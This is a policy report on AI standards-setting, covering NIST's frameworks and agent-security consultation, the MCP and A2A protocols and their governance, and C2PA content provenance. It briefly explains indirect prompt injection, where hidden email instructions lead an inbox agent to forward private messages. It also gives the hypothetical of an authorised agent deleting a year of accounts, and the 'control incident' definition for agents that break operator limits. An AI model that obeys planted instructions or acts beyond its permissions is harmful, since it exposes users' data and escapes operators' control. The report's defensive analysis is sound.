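NIST can't require companies to follow the AI RMF, but state law can give them a reason to. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids a few practices, such as building an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and penalties reach $200,000 for a violation that a company cannot correct. A company has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version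 of the AI RMF's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

A company that follows the profile but learns of a violation from the attorney general does not qualify for this defence, because it has not met the condition about internal review. The main prohibitions also require intent, so a careful company is unlikely to need the defence. It may be more useful as a reason for a compliance department to choose NIST's text over a less familiar one.

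Colorado's 2024 AI law, as enacted, went further by requiring most companies that use high-risk AI to run a risk management programme and by making the latest AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 standards for judging whether the programme was reasonable. It also offered a defence to a company that found and corrected a violation itself and otherwise complied with either text or an equivalent framework. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore had a direct legal use in Colorado's law, although it gives providers no presumption of conformity in Europe.

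That law was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 Colorado's legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the law to 30 June 2026, which left companies unsure whether the defence would survive.

Both states referred to the newest version of NIST's text, not to a fixed edition. When NIST revises the generative AI profile, it changes what a Texas company must do to use the defence, without a vote by the Texas legislature. Commenters who persuade NIST to soften a recommendation could affect state law, and so could anyone in Washington with authority over NIST.

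NIST's frameworks can also gain influence without legislation. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises financial institutions that these frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers put in contracts. Pillsbury offers to help clients write comments to NIST, so it has a reason to stress this influence, but others agree. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, Wallsten and Lam (2026) expect courts to use a NIST standard as a benchmark of reasonable care and insurers to use it when they set terms.

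### The instruction of July 2025

In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

The instruction affects the framework's substance, since one of the categories under "Govern" asks organisations to prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risks. The generative AI profile also treats false and misleading content as a separate risk. The White House named only the framework, but if NIST makes the same cuts in the profile, it will change the text that Texas law refers to.

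NIST has been slow to respond. In August 2026, 13 months after the instruction, NIST was still repeating it on its website and stating that a revised version was in progress. Version 1.0 remained online, including a passage on how AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes". NIST also kept building on the framework while the revision was pending, as the April concept note shows.

The 240 organisations had 18 months to shape the framework but no formal means of defending it afterwards. The president's administration can order NIST to delete a subject from the framework, whereas a government that wanted to delete one from a finished ISO standard would have to win a vote of national bodies. Participants can still influence how the framework deals with subjects the administration accepts, such as security, but a well-argued comment in favour of keeping the workforce category probably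 has little chance of succeeding.

NIST's vocabulary changed much faster. In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, announced that NIST's US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that the federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although some experts found the new term more aspirational than accurate. New NIST documents refer to AI agents as "SI agents".

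According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure US dominance of international standards.

NIST's consultations are still more open than some alternatives. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that in August the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models but had not released it. Outsiders could not read it or comment on it.

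### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: to support industry-led agent standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, to encourage open-source protocols for agents, and to advance research on agent security and identity. The initiative responded to a concern that companies would hold back from using agents they could not trust or connect to their other software.

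NIST had already opened its main consultation on 8 January, when its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register, with comments due by 9 March. NIST asked about threats to agents, ways to protect and test them, and limits on where they operate. One of the threats was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. An agent that manages someone's inbox might then follow those instructions and forward private messages.

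A separate concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, open for comment until 2 April, dealt with identity and authorisation. If an agent orders €5,000 of supplies, for example, the seller needs to know whose agent it is and whether it may spend that much. The Center wanted to explore whether existing identity standards could cover such cases. According to Pillsbury, the work may lead to a demonstration project.

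CAISI also planned online listening sessions in April on barriers to using AI in finance, health care and education. Organisations had to apply by 20 March and describe their relevant experience. This format suits a hospital or bank that has practical problems to report but no staff to write a long technical submission. It is less useful to outsiders, who can't trace a remark made in a meeting as easily as a published letter.

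### Who answered the call on agent security

Wallsten and Lam counted more than 80 substantive comments on agent security. They name 71 organisations, which the table groups by type. Some classifications are debatable because, for example, a non-profit may have corporate members.

| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 40 | Amazon, OpenAI, Okta, JPMorgan Chase |
| Trade associations and other industry groups | 13 | TechNet, BSA, Frontier Model Forum |
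| Think tanks and policy non-profits | 6 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Partnership on AI |
| Universities and their research centres | 4 | Princeton, MIT |
| Public bodies and national standards committees | 2 | California Privacy Protection Agency, Japan's committee for SC 42 |
| Other groups and technical projects | 6 | OpenID Foundation |

Companies and industry groups make up 53 of the 71, or 75%, well above the 55% that Corporate Europe Observatory found for corporations and consultancies in its sample of JTC 21. No trade union or general consumer organisation is on the list, although anyone could comment without paying a fee or travelling. Money is therefore not the only obstacle. These groups may lack people who know enough about agent security, or may see little point in answering technical questions from an agency that describes itself as industry's point of contact.

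The list leaves out the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, whose *NIST RFI Response* drew on its research into real incidents with agents. It also omits two industry coalitions whose comments the Center for Cybersecurity Policy published. The government's document numbers run past 530, which suggests that several hundred shorter submissions were left out too. If many of those came from private individuals, industry's share of all the comments would be much lower, though probably not its share of the detailed ones.

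### What the commenters wanted

The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing publications to cover agents instead of starting a new framework. Amazon, Microsoft and the telecommunications association USTelecom asked for this, as did the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Large companies have already organised their security work around NIST's publications, so an extension would cost them less than a new framework. But the university group's support suggests that the idea has other merits too. Trade associations also wanted the guidance to stay voluntary and avoid detailed prescriptions. According to Cybersecurity Dive, groups representing banks and software companies asked for example implementations that their members could copy.

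Many commenters argued that developers can't rely on a model to refuse harmful instructions. Some cited research in which attacks that adapt to a model's defences succeeded more than 90% of the time. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others therefore wanted at least one safeguard that follows fixed rules and runs outside the model, such as a program that blocks any payment above a set limit. CrowdStrike sells security software and would benefit from such a recommendation, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

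Companies' proposals on identity were closer to their own products. Okta, which manages digital identities, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming service for agents based on domain names. If NIST recommended either design, competitors would have to build their products around it.

Wallsten and Lam think it would be hard for one company to capture the whole framework, because the comments come from firms at many layers of the technology. They worry more about NIST's choice of a single identity design, which could give the winner a lasting advantage. That concern makes the difficulty of capturing the whole framework less reassuring, because a company can profit without controlling all of it. Okta, for example, would gain a great deal from winning on identity alone.

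ACT, an association of app developers, was the only commenter to directly raise the effect on competition. It warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small developers. For example, a rule that every agent must run on its own virtual machine might be trivial for Amazon but expensive for a five-person firm. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, recommended that kind of isolation because agents share the core of one operating system under the lighter alternative. Cognition's security argument is sound, but NIST would have to weigh it against the cost to small firms.

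### Whether the comments changed anything

In spring 2026, NIST published a summary of the comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). The agency reported wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that ordinary cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help companies share information and promote standards. The summary is evidence that NIST read the comments, but it doesn't show whether the agency acted on them.

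Comments to NIST are most likely to have a real effect on the definition of an incident. According to Wallsten and Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the existing definitions did not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. US federal law defines a security incident partly as harm done "without lawful authority". If a company gives an agent permission to tidy its files and the agent deletes a year of accounts, staff might not know whether to treat the deletion as a security incident. Anthropic (2026) sent its comments on 9 March, the last day of the consultation.

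Seven months later, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency covered much of this gap with a definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also help companies that use them.

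In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report that lists as future work an update of SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic and Microsoft had found this guide, among other texts, unsuitable.

The order of events is consistent with the two companies having influenced NIST, but there are other explanations. The report came out of a workshop in May with more than 400 participants, any of whom could have made the same point. NIST also cited the White House's AI Action Plan as a reason for the work, and that plan came out almost eight months before the comments were due. The agencies would probably have addressed agents that exceed their instructions anyway. Anthropic and Microsoft may have affected how soon they did so or how they worded it, but the public documents don't show whether they did.

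The evidence that commenters influenced NIST's other publications is weaker. The concept note on critical infrastructure builds on the AI RMF, as most commenters wanted, but it came out only 29 days after the deadline, so NIST had probably planned it before reading their letters. On 9 November the agency released a draft that extends its classification of attacks on AI to cover agents. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) attributes the draft to a literature review, conversations with experts and the agency's own research. NIST had already updated the classification in 2025, and a new edition would have had to cover agents even if no one had asked.

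Influence is especially hard to prove when NIST issues a request for information, because it has not yet published a draft to compare with the later text. Influence is easier to prove with the draft on attacks, because a company that proposes a specific sentence can check whether it appears in the final version. Comments on that draft are open until 18 December 2026.

Participants can also reach NIST through a new consortium, which the agency describes in its news listing as having six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI. Consortium members will probably have more regular contact with NIST than someone who sends a single letter. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI during procurement. If those evaluations draw on NIST's guidance for agents, companies that want federal contracts will have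 a strong reason to follow it.

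## Agent protocols written by companies

By the time NIST asked in January 2026 how to secure agents, companies had already written the two best-known protocols for connecting them. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links an agent to tools and data, in November 2024. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), which links agents to one another, in April 2025. Anyone can use either protocol for free, and neither went through a vote of national bodies.

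A shared protocol saves developers a lot of work. If 10 applications each need to reach 100 tools and every pair needs its own connection, developers have to write 1,000 connections. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool has to support it only once, so developers write 110 implementations.

### A request to a tool

An MCP connection links a client, which is part of the application that runs the agent, to a server, which is a program that offers tools such as a search of a company's files. The client can request a list of the server's tools, and the model picks one. In an example from MCP's July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), an agent searches for "otters" using a request with five main parts.

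| Part of the request | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol version | 2026-07-28 | Tells the server which edition of the rules applies |
| Method | tools/call | Asks the server to run a tool |
| Tool name | search | Picks the tool |
| Arguments | "otters" | Gives the tool what it needs |
| Client information | my-app, version 1.0 | Names the application |

The server runs the search and returns the results, which the application passes to the model. If the tool first needs input from the user, the server replies with a request for it, and the client resends its original request with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this to check with users before an agent runs a query that would delete data.

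The protocol leaves much of the security to the people who implement it. "My-app" is only the name the application gives itself, and a dishonest program could use the same one. Clients "should" identify themselves, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), so even the name is not strictly required. MCP's separate sign-in rules, based on the widely used OAuth standard, let a server check that a user has granted access. But the server's operator decides which files that user may search, and the application's developer decides when the agent must stop and ask.

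Companies also have to build or buy their own way to record a full history of what an agent did if they need one, for example to meet the AI Act's logging duties for a hiring tool. MCP's Logging feature never provided that history. It carries diagnostic messages from server to client. Under the July 2026 revision, developers should not use the feature in new products, though it will keep working for at least a year.

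### A request to another agent

A2A connects an agent to another agent, which may belong to a different company. Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to get a quote for 500 pumps. The supplier's agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. The manufacturer's agent reads the card and sends a task. The supplier's agent reports that it is working on the task and later returns the quote. Neither company needs to know which model or software the other uses.

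According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*, the project finished version 1.0 on 12 March 2026. This version introduced cryptographic signatures for agent cards. A valid signature shows that the supplier issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the quote is fair or that the purchasing agent may spend the manufacturer's money. Google Cloud and PayPal are developing a separate Agent Payments Protocol to handle payment authorisation.

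Each company also decides what to record. If the two later disagree about whether the manufacturer ordered 500 pumps or 5,000, the outcome may depend on which company kept better logs.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

In 2025, Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The A2A project's other founding organisations included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. That August, IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A.

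The Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic contributed MCP, the payments company Block contributed an open-source agent called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. A2A joined these projects on 17 August 2026. The table shows the fees and rights listed on the foundation's *Members* page.

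| Level | Fee for Linux Foundation members | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limited to eight members) | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat and full votes on key decisions |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate a candidate for a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | May join working groups and nominate people for committees |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and public bodies) | Free | May take part in projects and events, without a vote or a board seat |

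Companies outside the Linux Foundation pay $5,000 to $20,000 more than its members. The eight Platinum members at the founding were AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They filled every Platinum place, so Huawei and JPMorgan Chase could not have bought a guaranteed seat when they joined in February 2026. According to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), each Platinum member also has a representative on the committee that reviews new projects. David Nalley of AWS chairs the board, and the treasurer is from Google.

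In December 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *AAIF Turns One* reported that the foundation had grown from 49 members and three projects at its start to 310 members and ten projects. It also had eight working groups, on subjects including identity, security and regulation.

### Who can change the text

Changes to the wording of MCP go through the project's own procedure, and a seat on the foundation's board does not include a vote on them. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced this procedure just over four months before the foundation existed. A contributor writes a proposal, finds a sponsor and takes the text through draft and review. The Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks, then vote on it.

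The Lead Maintainers rank above the Core Maintainers. Under the governance rules of Model Context Protocol, they can veto any decision and appoint or remove Core Maintainers. Only they can propose changes to these rules, and each change needs the support of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers. The rules compare the role to a "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a common term in open-source software for a founder who makes the final decisions.

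The first two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, had created MCP at Anthropic. By July 2026 the leads were Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, according to PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear*. Anthropic's competitors also have some say. Nick Cooper of OpenAI, for example, is a Core Maintainer and sits on the foundation's board.

This procedure is much faster than that of ISO or CEN. MCP had five editions in its first 20 months, while EN 18286 took nearly 38 months to reach its first. But opponents of an ISO draft can appeal and vote against it through their national bodies, whereas someone who loses an argument about MCP has to persuade the maintainers or start a rival version. A rival is legally easy to start, but few people would want one that their tools don't support.

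The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues that A2A's competing partners will stay together only under "governance that no single participant controls". The announcement does not name the people who approve changes to A2A. MCP's leads hold a veto, so this kind of balance depends there partly on whom they appoint and how much they defer to those appointees.

### Three changes in the July 2026 edition

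One change in the July edition involves Tasks, a feature AWS contributed for tools that take a long time to run. If an agent asks a server to run tests that last 40 minutes, the application can check on the job now and then instead of keeping a connection open. Tasks was first an experimental part of the core specification. The maintainers then accepted a proposal to redesign it and move it into an official extension, which developers can leave out.

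The change solved a problem for AWS's own customers. AWS sells AgentCore, a service for running agents and MCP servers, and its vice president Swami Sivasubramanian promoted Tasks and AgentCore together in the release post. Outsiders can therefore use public records to connect the company, the feature and the product, which they usually cannot do for JTC 21. Even without AWS, another company might well have proposed something similar for MCP, since A2A already had a way to follow long tasks.

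The largest change removed sessions. Before the release, the Agentic AI Foundation explained that MCP's designers originally had in mind one application, such as Claude Desktop, talking to a program on the same computer. The client opened a session, and its later requests had to go back to the same copy of the server. This worked on a laptop but was awkward for a company running 50 copies for thousands of customers. Now every request contains what the server needs to know, so any copy can answer it.

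According to the project, developers had asked for this change more than for almost anything else. It helps hosting companies most directly, and AWS, Cloudflare, Netlify and Google Cloud praised it. Advertising technology firms had to rebuild servers that relied on sessions. The project now promises at least twelve months' warning before it removes a feature.

The third group of changes dealt with signing in. Suppose an accounting agent connects to a bank's server and to a fraudster's. When the user signs in at the bank, the bank sends the agent's application a one-time code to exchange for access. If the fraudster has confused the application about who sent the code, the application may give it to the fraudster. Under the new rule, the application must check the name in the sign-in service's reply before using the code. The rule recommends that the service include its name but doesn't require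 it, so the application may have no name to check.

Other changes were more about convenience. One addressed the problem that some sign-in services were rejecting desktop and command-line programs for not declaring what type of application they were. MCP is also phasing out a method that had applications register separately with each sign-in service. Instead, an application publishes one description of itself that every service can read.

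MCP implementers had told the maintainers that they spent most of their integration time on authorisation, so the changes save them work. The changes also suit companies that sell identity systems. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says that MCP servers can now connect to systems such as Microsoft's Entra and Okta without workarounds. The release post lists several of these proposals by number but does not credit any of them to a company.

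### How many people use them

MCP's developers count downloads of its software development kits, the ready-made code for building clients and servers. In July 2026 the project reported close to half a billion downloads a month, and Anthropic reported more than 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. By December total downloads had passed 5 billion, 4.5 billion of them in the previous twelve months.

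These numbers show rapid growth but greatly overstate the number of users. A company's automated systems may download the same package every time they test a program, which can mean hundreds of downloads a day for one product. The foundation's 2026 survey of its members, a more direct measure of adoption, found that 89% used MCP or were evaluating it. However, that figure doesn't separate users from evaluators, and organisations that pay to join an agent foundation are unlikely to be typical. One figure for actual use comes from Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. Agents now make nearly 20% of its customers' interactive queries each month.

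There is less evidence for A2A. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted more than 150 supporting organisations, but an organisation can support a protocol without using it. In November, Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reported that only 5 of 22 AI firms used the protocol.

A2A does have some large deployments, however. Huawei has made it the standard link between Celia, the assistant built into its devices, and the agents inside other apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to Celia and to other phone makers' assistants in the same way, so that users can ask the assistant to send a message or start a video call.

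### Where the money goes

The specifications are free, so companies earn money from what they build around them. AWS, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Netlify all host agents or MCP servers. Smaller companies sell hosting for thousands of servers at once, or software that controls which tools a company's agents may use. A hosting company benefits from a simpler protocol even if it wrote none of it.

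Anthropic's main advantage is probably its early lead. Claude's directory lists more than 950 MCP servers, and other companies pay to build and maintain many of them. Competitors' applications can use the same servers, so Anthropic gave up exclusive access to them. That was likely worthwhile, because far fewer companies would have built a connection that worked only with Claude.

The directory gives Anthropic some control that the open protocol does not. Anyone can write an MCP server, but developers who want theirs listed in Claude's directory have to submit it to Anthropic. If it is accepted, they get a dashboard that shows how it performs in Claude. Anthropic has also added features for large customers, such as letting an administrator approve a connection once for a whole company.

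Payments could be worth more than any of this. If agents start to buy things, whoever authorises the purchases may collect a fee on each one. Five of the 22 companies that joined the foundation as Gold members in February and May 2026 work mainly in payments or digital currencies: American Express, Circle, Global Payments, Stripe and TRON.

Identity is another possible source of income, because companies that sell names will have millions of new customers if most agents eventually need a registered name. GoDaddy, which had suggested to NIST basing agents' names on internet domains, became a Gold member in May, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). The Linux Foundation has also taken in a separate project, the Agent Name Service, for finding agents and verifying their identities.

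Buyers of AI also gain. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) pointed out that common protocols make it easier to choose suppliers by cost or performance. A company that has connected its files through MCP can try a different model without rebuilding every connection. This limits how much more any one model developer can charge before customers switch.

### What the formal bodies are doing

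Official standards bodies have started several projects on agents. The closest to A2A is at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. ITU's *Technical Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability* (2025) lists four supporters, all Chinese companies. In January 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic standards, was preparing a working group that could also compete with A2A. Raggett (2026) described the plan on a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list.

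| Body | Work on agents | Supporters or partners | Latest known status | Relation to MCP and A2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU, Study Group 21 | Requirements for connecting agents | Ant Group, Huawei, Alibaba and ZTE | Registered in November 2025, due in December 2027 | Overlaps with both; its summary mentions neither |
| ITU, Study Group 13 | Report on agent communication in mobile networks | Contacts with an ETSI group on network intelligence | Agreed in July 2026 | Concerns the network that carries the messages |
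| ITU, Study Group 17 | Programme on agent security and trust, with a focus group on identity | Invited SC 42 and the ISO/IEC security committee | Invitation sent in July 2026 | Could cover what both leave open |
| IEC, Technical Committee 65 | Use cases for agents in industrial automation | Marked as of interest to an ISO/IEC committee on connected devices | Ballot closed in October 2026 | Describes uses, not a protocol |
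| IETF | Protocols for linking agents to tools and to other agents | Not named in Raggett's message | In preparation in January 2026 | Would compete with both |

According to the ITU item's summary, a lack of standard frameworks leads to incompatible systems and high costs. But Google had launched A2A seven months before the ITU registered the item. The four companies may have meant that no official standard existed, or they may have wanted one from a body where governments have more influence and American companies have less.

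Huawei supports the ITU project, but it also pays for Gold membership of the Agentic AI Foundation and uses A2A in its own devices, so Huawei, at least, is not simply trying to replace A2A. A large company can easily afford to take part in both processes. If the ITU adopts something close to A2A, Huawei's products will already fit, and if it writes something different, Huawei will have helped to write it.

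ISO and IEC seem to be moving more slowly. In May 2026, JTC 1 (2026), the parent committee of SC 42, published highlights of its plenary that mention the metaverse, 3D printing and brain-inspired computing but not agents. It also started a survey on subjects for future standards. According to a list of new projects from ISO (2026), SC 42's proposals in April included two on assessing whether AI systems meet requirements. Such standards could cover agents without naming them.

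So far, the company protocols have borrowed more from the formal bodies than those bodies have borrowed from them. MCP's sign-in rules use OAuth, an IETF standard, and their check against stolen codes comes from another, RFC 9207. OAuth was a sensible choice because thousands of companies had already tested it. ISO and IEC could later adopt MCP or A2A through their fast route for outside specifications, but the official edition of a protocol that changes every few months would soon be out of date.

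### Should practice come first?

The best argument for letting companies go first is that they could not have known in 2024 what agents would need. MCP's sessions looked reasonable until people tried to run servers for thousands of users. A committee that started in November 2024 and worked at the pace of EN 18286 would finish in January 2028, perhaps with the same mistake in a text that was harder to change. Competition also reduced the number of formats without an official decision, as when IBM merged its protocol into A2A. CAISI's agent initiative similarly supports industry-led standards.

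But fast-changing protocols are hard to keep up with. Rohit Ghumare, who had written an early guide to A2A, warned after version 1.0 that "almost everything in the 2025 guides, mine included, is now wrong". Companies that can't keep rebuilding may stay on old versions, along with any security problems in them. MCP's check against stolen sign-in codes arrived more than a year after its servers first became available over the internet, and signed agent cards came 11 months after A2A's launch.

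The more serious objection is that people who don't use the software have little say in which problems get fixed. When developers complained about sessions and rejected sign-ins, the maintainers responded. But the people who most need a record of what an agent did are often not its users. A job applicant rejected by an agent, or a shop that receives an agent's mistaken order, does not download the software and has no reason to follow its proposals. Consumer groups can join the foundation for free as Associates, but they cannot vote.

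Formal standards have not protected these people any sooner. JTC 21's standards on logging and human oversight were still unfinished in October 2026, and the ITU's programme on agent security is at an early stage. Moving MCP to a standards body would therefore probably slow the technical work without delivering the safeguards earlier.

Governments and large buyers can set conditions for agents before a protocol is settled. A public agency could require that any agent it buys ask a person before spending more than €1,000 and keep a record of each action for two years. A supplier could meet both conditions with MCP, A2A or whatever replaces them. The protocols would matter only if they made such records difficult to keep, and nothing in the July edition appears to do that.

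The Agentic AI Foundation expects companies to make "great progress" on agent identity and authorisation in 2027, the same year it expects agents to complete transactions and make payments. If the payments come before that progress, banks and shops will have to decide who bears the loss when an agent buys something its owner didn't want.

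## Content provenance standards and the rules on labelling AI content

Companies have also written the leading specification for provenance, which is information on where a picture, video or recording came from and how it has changed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a consortium founded in 2021, publishes the specification as Content Credentials. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content now requires something very similar from the companies that sign it, though it never mentions the coalition.

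### From the camera to the reader

Suppose that a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street and a newspaper crops it before publication. With Content Credentials, the picture gains a record in four steps:

1. The camera writes a few statements about the picture, such as the time and the camera model. It also calculates a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the image.
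2. The camera bundles the statements and the hash, signs the bundle with a secret key and attaches it to the file. The signed bundle is a "manifest".
3. The newspaper's editing software crops the picture and adds a second manifest, which records the crop and refers back to the first. The software signs it with its own key.
4. A reader's software recalculates the hash and checks the signatures. It then checks whether the certificates behind them come from an issuer on its list of trusted ones.

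A certificate links a cryptographic key to its owner. C2PA (2025) uses X.509 certificates, which websites also use to prove their identity, because it prefers existing technology to new technology.

If every check succeeds, the reader knows which products signed the picture and that nobody has changed it since the last signature, but not whether the street flooded. The photographer could have pointed the camera at a screen showing an AI-generated flood, and the camera would have signed that picture too. An AI image generator can attach the same kind of record, stating that the picture is artificial.

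### When the record is missing

The provenance record is stored in a file's metadata, the information kept alongside the content. Metadata can disappear when someone copies, converts or re-uploads the file, according to a legal guide on Mondaq. A screenshot also omits it. The picture then looks like one from a camera that doesn't sign its images, so a missing record isn't evidence that a picture is fake.

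A watermark is harder to remove because it is a pattern in the content itself, too faint for people to notice, but it also has weaknesses.

| | Signed record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Location | In the file, next to the content | In the pixels, the sound or the choice of words |
| After a screenshot | Lost | Often survives |
| Information | Can hold a full editing history | Usually a mark or a short identifier |
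| Who can check it | Anyone with software for the open format | Usually only someone with access to the right detector |
| Result of the check | The signature is valid or it isn't | A probability, with some false alarms |
| Plain text, as in a chat | Not possible | Possible, but less reliable for short passages |

False alarms matter most when few pictures carry a watermark. Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 pictures, 100 of which have a watermark. A detector that finds 95 of those but wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 would raise 99 false alarms, so slightly more than half of its warnings would be wrong.

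The two methods can work together if a watermark holds an identifier that leads to a copy of the record in an online database, which lets a reader recover the history after a screenshot. The coalition's membership papers list recovering missing records among the technical group's tasks. The papers come from the Joint Development Foundation, the non-profit that provides the coalition's legal structure.

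### Who runs the coalition

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo verification company Truepic founded C2PA, according to Dublin Core's *C2PA Content Credentials*. They published the first version of the specification in January 2022. Sony joined the steering committee that March (C2PA, 2022), and Google and OpenAI followed in the first half of 2024.

C2PA's *Membership* now lists 11 committee members: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony, TikTok, Truepic and the advertising group Publicis. Arm and Intel have moved to lower levels of membership. The table gives the fees and rights in the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025).

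| Level | Yearly fee | Members | Main rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | $35,000 | 11 | Approve final specifications and new members; join every working group |
| General | $5,000 | 37 | Join every working group and vote there |
| Contributor | Free | Several hundred | Join the working groups that the steering committee chooses, without a vote when consensus fails |

Steering and General members must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which charges separately. The steering fee has risen from $27,000 in an earlier version of the agreement, but it is still a tenth of what the Agentic AI Foundation charges Linux Foundation members for a guaranteed board seat. The fee probably doesn't keep large companies off the committee.

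If the steering committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs 75% of its active members. When all 11 are active, that is nine votes, so any three members can block a specification. The several hundred Contributors include the New York Times, Agence France-Presse and many start-ups. They can propose text but can't vote on whether it becomes final.

Coalition members may not disclose unpublished discussions without approval, a rule much like that of CEN and CENELEC. But the coalition has released drafts for public review.

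Members of the technical working group mostly cannot charge for patents that are essential to the specification. They agree to license these patents without royalties unless they give notice of an exclusion before the specification is adopted.

### The attempt to make it an ISO standard

By August 2024 the coalition had sent its specification to ISO for fast-track approval, according to slides from C2PA (2024). This route skips the working drafts and goes almost directly to a vote of national bodies. The specification went to a subcommittee on document formats, TC 171/SC 2, rather than the AI subcommittee, SC 42. TC 171/SC 2 maintains the standard for PDF, which Adobe invented, so Adobe had been through this process there before.

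ASIS&T, an association of information professionals, said in its notice *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* that a positive vote would lead to publication. "DIS" is ISO's abbreviation for an enquiry draft. But DIN's project record, *Authenticity of information*, which dates a draft to January 2025, now lists the document as ISO/CD 22144. "CD" means a committee draft, which is one stage earlier.

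The change of label suggests that the fast track failed, either because the draft lost the vote or because it drew so many comments that the subcommittee decided to rework it. The public records don't show which countries objected, if any did. C2PA says it released version 2.3 of its specification in February 2026, but the text it sent to ISO dates from around version 2.1, so a finished ISO standard could be out of date when it appears.

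### The EU's code of practice

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. An organisation that uses AI to make a deepfake must also tell the audience. The long postponement for high-risk systems did not cover these duties. The European Commission's online guide, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, with an extension to 2 December for systems already on the market.

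The Commission's AI Office appointed six independent experts to draft a code of practice without waiting for a harmonised standard. They started in November 2025, with Kalina Bontcheva chairing the working group on marking and Anja Bechmann the one on visible labels. In the introduction to the *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025) counted 187 written submissions to a public consultation. AI companies, developers of marking methods, large platforms, academics and civil society groups also took part in meetings and surveys. They could propose wording, but the six experts decided what went into the text.

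The process was more open than JTC 21's in one respect, because the European Commission published a full list of the working groups' participants. It was also much faster than the work on EN 18286. The final code came out on 10 June 2026, about seven months after drafting began.

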